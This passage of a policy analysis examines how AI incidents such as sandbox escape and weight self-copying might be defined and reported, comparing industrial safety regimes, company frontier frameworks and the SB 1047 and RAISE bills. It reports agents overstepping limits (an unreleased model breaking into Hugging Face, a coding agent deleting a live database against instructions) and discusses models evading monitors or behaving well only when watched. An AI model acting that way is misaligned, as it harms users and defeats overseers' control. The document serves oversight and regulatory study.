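The chemical standard also uses more than one boundary. Many tanks stand inside a dike, a wall built to catch spills, which the industry calls secondary containment. Oil that overflows the tank but stays inside the dike has still escaped primary containment, so a large enough spill is a Tier 1 event. A separate severity score counts only the material that gets past the dike. An AI rule could likewise record an agent's exit from its sandbox as an event and give it a higher severity score if the agent also left the developer's network.

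The severity score is less convincing than the tiers. It is the sum of the points for five kinds of consequence, each scored at 1, 3, 9 or 27. A release of one to three times the Tier 1 quantity scores 1 point, so the 600 kg leak would score 1 if there was no dike. An employee's death scores 9, as does a release of 9 to 27 times that quantity. The American Petroleum Institute says it intends no "equating of consequences from one category to the next", but it is hard to see how a sum could avoid that. The tiers only sort events, so a death and a gas leak can share a tier without implying that they are equally bad.

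The cutoffs are conventions, and the industry has changed them. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reported that a vote had raised the Tier 1 threshold for fire and explosion damage from $25,000 to $100,000. Under the new figure, a fire that did $50,000 of damage and hurt nobody would move from Tier 1 to Tier 2, although it would be just as dangerous.

Counting releases produces enough data to show a trend, while fatal accidents alone would be too rare to show much. The American Petroleum Institute's five-year average release rates for American refineries have fallen by about a third in both tiers since 2012, but have leveled off recently. Refineries report their own events, so some of the fall could reflect changes in reporting.

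### Where event definitions cause trouble

The British regulator is revising its list, partly because some employers have used its wording to avoid reporting. Several types of diving incident count only if they cause "a significant risk of personal injury to a diver". The Health and Safety Executive's *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* (2026) calls this wording "highly subjective" and proposes deleting it, which would add an estimated 7 or 8 reports a year. This is evidence against making the duty to report an event depend on a forecast of harm, at least where the reporting company makes the forecast.

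The same consultation also proposes such a qualifier for objects that fall from buildings under construction. These falls happen all the time, so the new category would cover only those that could cause death or, in one version of the wording, a specified injury. The regulator still expects about 450 reports a year. A qualifier seems easier to justify for a common event like a dropped tool than for a rare one like a trapped diver.

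A list also goes out of date. During maintenance on a British tunnel-boring machine, water burst into a chamber where people were working in compressed air, and they needed an emergency decompression to escape. The incident was not reportable, because the schedule covers mines but not tunnels. It also covers oil and gas wells but not geothermal wells. The regulator wants to close both gaps, more than a decade after the regulations took effect. AI changes much faster than drilling, so a statutory list of AI events would need a quicker way to add new ones.

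Clear rules do not guarantee accurate reporting. The Health and Safety Executive estimates that 8.2% of the reports it receives, about 7,700 a year, are not required, and it suspects that some employers send them as a legal precaution. About half of reportable non-fatal injuries appear to go unreported. Near misses may be reported even less often, because there is no injured person to complain.

The regulator estimates that an unnecessary report costs a business only about £12, for 23.5 minutes of a manager's time. That excludes the investigation, which the employer has to do anyway. The investigation could be the main expense for an AI developer with thousands of agents' logs to read.

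Regulators can also shorten a list of reportable events that proves too long. The American nuclear rule dates from 1983, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reports of events "of little or no safety significance". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends the opposite order for AI, starting narrow and widening later. Starting broad lets the regulator read the reports before deciding which ones it doesn't need, but it requires enough staff to read them.

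### The American cyber incident law

The closest comparison with AI is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires organizations in sectors such as energy, health care and finance to report a "covered cyber incident" to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours. Congress set minimum criteria but left the full definition to the agency, and the reporting duty cannot begin until the agency issues a final rule.

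The agency proposed a definition in April 2024. An incident would count if it led to a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in a computer system, a serious impact on the safety of operations, or a disruption of the organization's business. Unauthorized access would also count if it came through a cloud provider or another supplier. The proposal did not set a numerical threshold for "substantial", which would depend on factors such as the type and volume of data and how long the loss lasted. Industry groups objected that the rule would cover too many organizations and too many minor incidents. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline, and the definition was still unsettled in mid-2026, more than four years after Congress passed the law.

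Leaving the definition to an agency avoids the outdated lists of the British system, but it can delay the whole reporting duty. Congress could have reduced that risk by writing a short list of clear events into the statute, to apply until the agency finished its rule.

CIRCIA also requires the victim to report. In the invented case, if the company whose server the agent entered was a covered organization, it would have to decide whether the copying of some commercial files was a substantial loss of confidentiality. It might not know that an AI agent was responsible. The developer, which had the logs, would have no duty under CIRCIA to report what its agent did to someone else. In the chemical, nuclear and pathogen systems, by contrast, the organization that keeps the hazard has to report.

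### Barriers and units of measurement

A refinery and its regulator can both inspect a tank and agree on where it ends. A sandbox is also a barrier, but it is largely software settings that the developer chooses and can change between runs. Two companies could give the same model different permissions, so the same action could count as an escape at one company and normal work at the other.

Chemical companies also agree on kilograms as a unit of measurement. Investigators could measure an AI agent's escape by the computers it reached, the data it copied or the hours before anyone noticed, but each of these can mislead. For example, one stolen password may matter more than a million stolen photographs. Researchers have proposed scales for AI loss of control, but none has the standing of the chemical industry's table.

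The nuclear test of whether a safety function would have worked is easier to apply to AI, because it doesn't require a physical boundary or a unit of quantity. A developer could regularly test whether it can stop every running copy of a model, and report any failure. However, AI developers mostly write their own specifications, while nuclear plants operate under technical specifications approved by the regulator, which set out what equipment must be working and when the reactor has to shut down.

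## Capability thresholds for autonomy in company frameworks, 2023 to 2026

AI developers can test a model before anyone uses it, so they can act before any reporting law applies. Since 2023 the leading companies have published frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards the companies intend to apply once a model has those abilities. Autonomy has been on those lists from the start, but the companies have changed what they mean by it.

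### Replication as the first threshold

In early 2023 OpenAI let a team from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test early versions of GPT-4. The team, which later became the independent evaluator METR, tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, meaning get money, rent computers and run copies of itself on them without human help. The team concluded that GPT-4 could not. Later that year it published 12 tasks related to replication, from finding a password in a file system to setting up a language model on a new server. Four agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude completed only the easiest tasks.

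Companies then wrote autonomous replication into their frameworks. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, made it a threshold for stronger safeguards. The research institute GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, the most serious level of "model autonomy" included a model that could survive and copy itself online with minimal human direction. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had a similar level.

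At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments specified no number of deaths, and each company chose its own thresholds. OpenAI (2025) cited the framework it had published before the summit when describing its progress on these promises.

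All three companies have since stopped using replication as an automatic trigger. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that replication, at the levels the company first had in mind, would not justify the stronger safeguards. In February 2025 Google DeepMind dropped its replication level and added deceptive alignment, the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2025 OpenAI moved replication to a list of research topics.

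Anthropic replaced the earlier threshold with one for the ability to automate AI research, reasoning that faster AI research could make every other threat develop very quickly. But this ability is a poor predictor of whether a model will escape. A model that excels at research engineering might never try to leave its sandbox, while a much weaker one might manage to copy itself to a rented server.

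### The current thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks AI self-improvement alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer would. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, this level triggers only security controls, which protect the model's weights from theft. Safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, would probably be triggered only by the cyber category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists replication, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards among its research topics, and no level of these capabilities triggers any requirements.

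The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI used that definition to decide which abilities to track. Testers decide whether a model has reached the High threshold by assessing how much engineering work it can do, not by estimating deaths. The chemical industry's table of release thresholds works similarly, but it uses units such as the kilogram, and autonomy has no comparable unit.

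OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, gives much lower figures. Its general definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Because of the word "includes", these figures are an example of severe harm and not necessarily the minimum. The document also has a loss of control category, which combines the European wording about directing, modifying or shutting down a model with the Californian wording about a model evading its developer or user.

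OpenAI's category has three tiers, none of which includes a casualty figure. A tier 2 model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. Because the tiers combine competence with stealth, a model that was mediocre at engineering but very good at evading detection would not fit any of them neatly. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and does not attach a particular safeguard to each one.

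Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, has two relevant categories. The first covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The second covers automated research. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms. If this measure normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would produce two years' growth in one, or 81-fold.

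Anthropic deliberately gives no casualty figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, gives examples such as existential threats, and addresses California's figures in a separate compliance document.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has the threshold closest to the ordinary meaning of loss of control. A model reaches it when its stealth and situational awareness are good enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". In the 2025 version, Google DeepMind called its misalignment levels exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The new version adds criteria but classes the level as one of "significant but not severe" harm. Google DeepMind promises to share information with governments only for the higher, severe class, so the promise does not cover this level.

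| Framework and category | Level that triggers action | What the company then does | Death or damage figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework: AI self-improvement | High: the help of a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Adds security controls | Only in the general definition of severe harm |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework: loss of control | Three tiers, with no fixed action for each | Decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Only in the general definition of systemic risk |
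| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Sabotage with catastrophic consequences is plausible | Publishes its evidence and overall risk assessment | None |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replaces all research staff, or AI progress doubles in speed | Adds security projects, internal monitoring and outside review | None |
| Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness | Google cannot rule out significant undermining of human control | Reassesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards if needed | None |
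| Google DeepMind: AI research | Progress accelerates substantially, or the model can do any research team's work at similar cost | Writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable | None |

### Testing whether a model could replicate

The UK government's AI Security Institute released RepliBench, one of the most direct tests of replication, in April 2025. The test divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the weights out of the developer's systems, running the copy on other computers, and keeping it running. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover these parts. An agent might have to rent a cloud computer, pass an identity check or copy weights from a protected server.

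The institute tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, or in nine if only the hardest tasks in each family counted. A model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Allowing ten attempts is therefore generous, but it is reasonable for an escape, where one success may be enough if nobody notices the failures.

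In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. Models have improved considerably since then, so 60% is now a low estimate for the best ones.

A model that scores high on separate tasks may not be able to complete them all in sequence. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of the four parts, independently of the others, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The simulated defenses may also be weaker than a real company's.

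Other errors make a model look less capable than it is. In reviewing its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. But it judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

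### Testing whether it would

RepliBench measures a model's ability to replicate itself. The testers tell the agent to do each task, so even a perfect score is no evidence that the model would try to replicate on its own. To test that disposition, they would have to give the model an opportunity to escape, without asking it to, and see what it does.

Disposition is harder to test than ability. A model that recognizes a disposition test can mislead its developer just by behaving well while it thinks someone is watching, whereas on an ability test it would have to fail deliberately. The behavior being tested for may also be very rare. If a model tries to escape once in every 10,000 runs, a developer that tests it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no attempts. If the developer then runs it a million times, it should expect about 100.

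It makes sense to base thresholds on ability because if a model cannot escape, its developer does not need to know whether it would. All three companies' definitions follow this approach. Anthropic asks whether a system could carry out sabotage "if directed toward this goal", and OpenAI's example for tier 2 is a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". However, ability thresholds also cover models that would never try to do these things. This matters little when crossing a threshold leads to closer monitoring and a written assessment, but it would matter much more if it led to a ban.

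Companies consider a model's disposition later, when deciding whether to proceed with a model that has reached a capability threshold. Google can accept the risk from a model at its stealth level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Anthropic expects early arguments for safety to rely heavily on what models cannot do, and later ones to include evidence that they are not inclined to deceive or sabotage. As models improve, the companies will therefore depend more on evidence about disposition, which is weaker than evidence about capability. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, warning that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts should consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

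### Thresholds in the summer of 2026

An incident at OpenAI tested how well a capability threshold works as an early trigger. In July, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, as reported in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. That is a sensible way to ration supervision, but it gives too little supervision to a model whose capabilities the company underestimates.

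The threshold worked better for Astra, a model that OpenAI was still preparing for release. On August 7, the company decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks from only a general goal. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools because it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

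The threshold that prompted action on autonomy was in the cyber category, not in self-improvement or loss of control. These risks are related, because an agent that can break into servers without help has much of what it needs to escape from the servers it runs on. But a company that looked only at its autonomy category would have missed the danger.

OpenAI also changed its automated monitoring, which now checks its most capable models' tool use in training and evaluation for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff receive the most urgent type of alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI had found that tests could miss a dangerous model, and this gives it a second, internal trigger that depends on events instead of tests. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it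 covers.

Another weakness of tests is that they can come too late. Google's framework requires a full assessment before a new model's first external release, though Google may test earlier. An agent can escape from the developer's own computers months before release. Once a model has reached the framework's stealth level, Google requires the risk to be acceptable before high-risk internal use, but not before further development of the model.

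### Thresholds that companies can rewrite

A company can also change its thresholds as a model approaches them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the automated-research threshold then in force. It added that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

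Under the old rules, Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed a capability threshold only with the required safeguards in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not. It still commits to delaying development in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over competitors and no strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

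In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. This criticism seems right even if Anthropic's argument about competition is too. The promise to pause was valuable mainly because it did not depend on what competitors did, and Anthropic withdrew it as its models were nearing the point where it would matter.

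Anthropic then revised the wording of the automated-research threshold in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that a model does not cross the threshold if AI is making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace is steady because other sources of progress have slowed. It is reasonable to repair a definition that nobody can apply, and Anthropic published its reasons each time. But Anthropic decides where the threshold lies and would also face the consequences of crossing it. In the chemical industry, by contrast, changes to the common standard go to a vote.

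Google DeepMind's April revision added thresholds and strengthened some of its security recommendations. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the revision an improvement overall, but criticized its thin governance section, its reliance on Google's own judgment, and its limited accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework too. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. The change would move assessment earlier, from release to training, where the July break-in suggests it is needed. It is less clear who would do the assessing. In *OpenAI preparedness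 team* (2026), Constantin relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

OpenAI had already weakened its commitments in 2025, when it revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes divided safety experts. Google likewise considers its recommended security levels of limited use to society unless the whole field adopts them. Anthropic concludes that its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

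## The first bills to list autonomous behavior as an incident, and the charge of vagueness, 2024 to 2025

While companies were rewriting their own thresholds, legislators in California and New York tried to write rules that companies could not change on their own. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Both bills would have required developers to report some kinds of autonomous behavior to the state even if no one had been hurt. Critics called the wording broad and vague. New York later adopted narrower definitions that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), came from California's 2025 law.

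### A very large harm and a list of smaller events

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Its duties centered on "critical harm", which included "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The definition also covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill set an exact threshold for damage but not for mass casualties.

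A separate definition determined what developers had to report. A safety incident was an event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring by means of" any of four things, so an event could count even if nobody was hurt. The first of the four was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The others were the theft, release or escape of model weights, the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model to cause or enable critical harm.

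New York's bill had the same structure as California's but different thresholds. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an archived copy of the bill as passed, defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime. A safety incident was either an actual critical harm or a listed event that "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The listed item on autonomous behavior used the same words as California's.

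Both bills therefore defined an incident by the type of event and a threshold for the size of harm. The event itself could be harmless, but it had to affect the risk of a catastrophe or reveal something about that risk.

| | SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a critical harm | Mass casualties, or for most kinds $500 million in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
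| Link between the event and that harm | The event must increase the risk | The event must be evidence of an increased risk |
| Report | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations, only where there was harm, theft or an imminent threat | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations |

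The link between event and harm changed more than it may appear, and the wording of New York's RAISE Act was better suited to near misses than that of SB 1047. Suppose that a model tries to break out of a sandbox and fails. The attempt has not made a disaster more likely, because the model was already just as dangerous. It may even have made one less likely, because the developer now knows about the danger. The developer could argue under SB 1047 that it had nothing to report, but under RAISE the attempt could be evidence that the risk was higher than anyone had thought.

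New York's bill also removed an ambiguity by requiring the incident itself to be one of the listed kinds. In California's wording, "by means of" could describe either how the incident raises the risk or how the eventual catastrophe happens. On the second reading, an incident could be anything that made an autonomous catastrophe more likely, such as a company dismissing the staff who monitor its models.

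In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. He did not criticize the incident definition, so his veto is weak evidence about whether that definition was too vague.

### A deleted database and a copied model

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up a slow search page. The agent decides that an old set of customer records is causing the delay and deletes the whole database, though nobody asked for or approved the deletion.

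If the agent runs on a frontier model, the deletion appears to fit the first item on both lists. The developer could object that the agent was carrying out the user's request, though badly. Whether behavior was "at the request of a user" depends on how one describes it, and neither bill had a rule for choosing between "speeding up the page" and "deleting the database". A court would probably choose the narrower description, "deleting the database", because the user would have refused if the agent had asked.

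The deletion would usually not meet the other part of the definition. The developer would have to consider whether it was evidence of a greater risk of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon or by conduct that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. An employee who wiped a database by mistake would not normally have committed a crime requiring intent or recklessness. Developers also already know that agents make mistakes like this, so they would learn little from another example.

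The answer could change if the agent got round a permission that blocked the deletion and then altered the logs, because the developer would then have evidence that its model can defeat controls and hide the result. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. That case came closer to counting as an incident because the agent broke an explicit instruction, although the loss was small.

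The company that trained the model would have had to report the deletion, even if another company built the agent. The model's developer might have learned of the deletion from a news story, and its 72 hours to report would have started then.

If a model copied its own weights to a rented server outside the company during routine research work, the event would fit the item on escaped weights, and probably the items on unrequested behavior and failed controls. The developer would almost certainly have to report it within 72 hours under either bill, even if the copy never ran.

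If engineers deleted the copy an hour later and confirmed that nobody had accessed it, the two bills might give different results. Under California's bill, the developer could argue that the risk had returned to its earlier level, while under New York's, the evidence about the model would remain.

The case is harder if the "outside server" was a fake that testers had built to see what the model would do. No weights escaped, but the model still did something nobody requested. RAISE had no exception for tests, so a literal reading might have required developers to report results they already publish in their safety reports. Legislators could fix this by exempting tests designed to provoke the behavior, as long as the exemption did not cover a real escape during a test.

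### Whether ordinary errors would count

The best-known criticism of New York's definition came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote on X in June 2025 that RAISE was "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions". He singled out "safety incident" as extremely broad and warned that unnecessary reports would distract developers from the big problems. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quoted the line about key definitions as a sign that even a company friendly to regulation had doubts.

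The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open-source AI, made a more general complaint, writing to New York's legislative leaders that the bill's risk and transparency requirements were vague and overly broad. SB 1047 had faced similar criticism that it was too broad, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025).

Clark's criticism is right about the list on its own. A model that refuses to write malware and a coding agent that runs an extra test before finishing are both behaving "other than at the request of a user". RAISE's item on unauthorized use would cover an employee who borrows a colleague's login. If a company's agents did 10 million tasks a day and took an unrequested action in one of every 10,000, the company would have 1,000 incidents a day under the list alone.

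But an event also had to be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause reading by a supporter of the bill, stressed this requirement. He took it to mean that a developer would report when something went wrong in a way that made the developer more worried about catastrophe. That interpretation excludes the refusal, the extra test and the borrowed login.

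It is less clear what happens to small increases. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its new model would work against human control. It expects such a model to delete something without being asked in 3% of long tasks, and a safe model to do so in 2%. One deletion then raises the developer's estimate from 0.1% to about 0.15%. Suppose also that a model working against human control would copy its own weights in one of every 1,000 long tasks, and a safe one in one of every million. A single copy then raises the estimate from 0.1% to about 50%.

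Both results are increases, and RAISE set no minimum. The word "demonstrable" probably excludes the deletion, because nobody could demonstrate such a small change with such uncertain figures, though a cautious lawyer might still advise reporting it. The over-inclusiveness objection therefore does not hold for the definition as a whole, but it still applies to borderline errors and test results. Requiring a "substantial" increase would exclude more of the borderline errors, but it would also give developers another word to dispute.

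### Whether the words gave fair notice

Vagueness is a different defect from breadth. A definition that covered "every action by every model" would be far too broad but clear. Critics of RAISE often made both charges at once, against several parts of the bill.

NetChoice, a technology trade association, told Governor Kathy Hochul in its *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025) that the bill would create liability for "vague, unpredictable, and ill-defined misuses". On its campaign page *Stop the RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network objected to how an earlier version of the bill defined critical harm and violations. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is one of the group's backers, according to *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, a report in the newsletter Transformer. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected that the bill banned deployments posing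 an "unreasonable risk" without giving examples, metrics or probabilities, which left the attorney general to decide what the phrase meant.

The complaint that "critical harm" is vague is weak, because 100 casualties and $1 billion are about as definite as a statute can be. (The Reason Foundation misstated the first figure as 100 million people.) The complaint about "unreasonable risk" is stronger, but it concerns the ban on deployment, not the duty to report. In the reporting duty, the words that may be too vague are "autonomously" and "increased risk".

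American courts can strike down a law for vagueness under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. A law fails if it does not give ordinary people a reasonable chance to know what it requires, or if its standards are so loose that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained how strictly courts should apply this test. A village near Chicago required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that displayed pipes and rolling papers near books and magazines about drugs, sued before the village had enforced the rule against it.

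The Court ruled against the shop. It reasoned that business regulation should face a more lenient test because it usually covers a narrower subject and because companies can be expected to consult the law before they act. They may also be able to ask the regulator what a rule means. Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. A law is also more likely to survive if it requires that the defendant acted knowingly. The test is stricter if the law threatens a constitutional right such as free speech.

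Most of these factors favor RAISE. Its penalties were civil, and it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training, all of which could afford lawyers. The reporting period began only when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

A challenger could point out that the bill did not tell any agency to issue guidance on what counted as an incident. NetChoice also argued that RAISE compelled speech, which could lead a court to apply the stricter test. That argument seems weaker for a short factual report to a regulator than for a safety plan that a company must publish. A challenger could also cite Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). In a part that no other justice joined, he questioned whether civil laws deserve leniency at all, because civil penalties can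 be harsher than criminal ones.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the case most relevant to "increased risk". The Court struck down part of a sentencing law that required judges to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. It also rejected the idea that having some clear applications makes a vague law valid, so the example of copied weights would not be enough to uphold RAISE. But the Court did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. A court would probably have upheld RAISE because it applied its standard to an actual incident, although the developer then had to consider a catastrophe that had not happened.

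A definition can satisfy the Constitution and still work badly. SB 1047 defined artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", but its incident list used "autonomously" without specifying a level. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that an earlier draft also used the word in its definition of critical harm. By August, legislators had replaced it in that definition with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but they left it in the incident list. New York's legislators also tightened their definition of critical harm, changing "limited" human intervention to "no meaningful" intervention, but the earlier version published by the New York State Senate has the same four kinds of incident as the final one.

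"Increased" is harder to apply than "autonomously", which the phrase "other than at the request of a user" mostly defines. Neither bill gave a baseline for increased risk, so a developer could compare the risk with its own estimate from the day before, its published assessment, or what an outside expert would have expected. Honest companies could choose different baselines, and the state could not then compare their reports.

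RAISE required each developer to describe how it tested whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Legislators could have written a better rule by using those tests as the baseline and requiring a report whenever a model did something that the developer's own assessment had treated as beyond its ability or very unlikely. The practical complaint about vagueness is therefore still valid, but it is a reason to redraft the definition, not to abandon event triggers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar complaint about undefined terms in a later federal proposal.

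### Whether 72 hours was too short

Clark also objected to the deadline and to the possibility of multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, argued that RAISE focused too much on models as the place to ensure safety and risked turning a technical challenge into "a bureaucratic burden". Transformer reported that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the bill an eviction notice for New York's AI startups.

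Alex Bores, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, replied to Clark on X and called parts of the thread misleading. He said RAISE applied only to companies spending over $100 million on computing for final training runs, which refutes the claim about startups. He added that New York's financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and that RAISE required only a short initial report. He also argued that courts usually keep the maximum fine for severe violations, and the bill's text supports him because it tied penalties to severity. Clark's better point was that "safety incident" was too broad, and Bores did not offer a narrower reading of the term.

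The report would have been brief, giving the date, the reasons the event qualified, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. To show how little this might involve, Mowshowitz wrote a two-sentence sample in which someone gained unauthorized access to a model and the company became more worried about future unauthorized access. But the sample omits the hardest part of the bill's requirement, a reason to think that *critical harm* had become more likely. A company might need more than three days to work that out after a complicated incident.

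Bores developed the comparison with cybersecurity in an op-ed, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, which noted that New York had remained the country's financial capital under rules that require firms to run security programs and notify the authorities of breaches. This is good evidence that large companies can meet a short deadline, but weaker evidence about the definition. A bank deciding whether a breach is serious enough to report mostly judges the effect on its own business, which it understands well, while an AI developer would have to judge the chance of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

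Encode, an advocacy group that supported RAISE, answered the cost argument by saying the requirements largely matched commitments companies had already made. This reply is more persuasive for written safety plans, which many developers had promised, than for reporting incidents to the state within three days.

The cost of writing reports is therefore a weak objection, but the penalties strengthen Clark's worry that there would be too many reports. Under RAISE, an unnecessary report would have cost a developer very little, while failing to send a required one could have cost up to $10 million. A careful company would report anything doubtful, as some British employers seem to do under RIDDOR. SB 1047 created less of this pressure because its largest penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

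Even so, a few large developers would have had to send a great many reports to overwhelm an adequately staffed state office. The 72-hour deadline survived Hochul's negotiations with legislators despite strong efforts to extend it to as many as 15 days, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). The negotiations cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which also reduced the incentive to report every doubtful case.

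## How California, New York and Illinois added a harm requirement, 2025 to 2026

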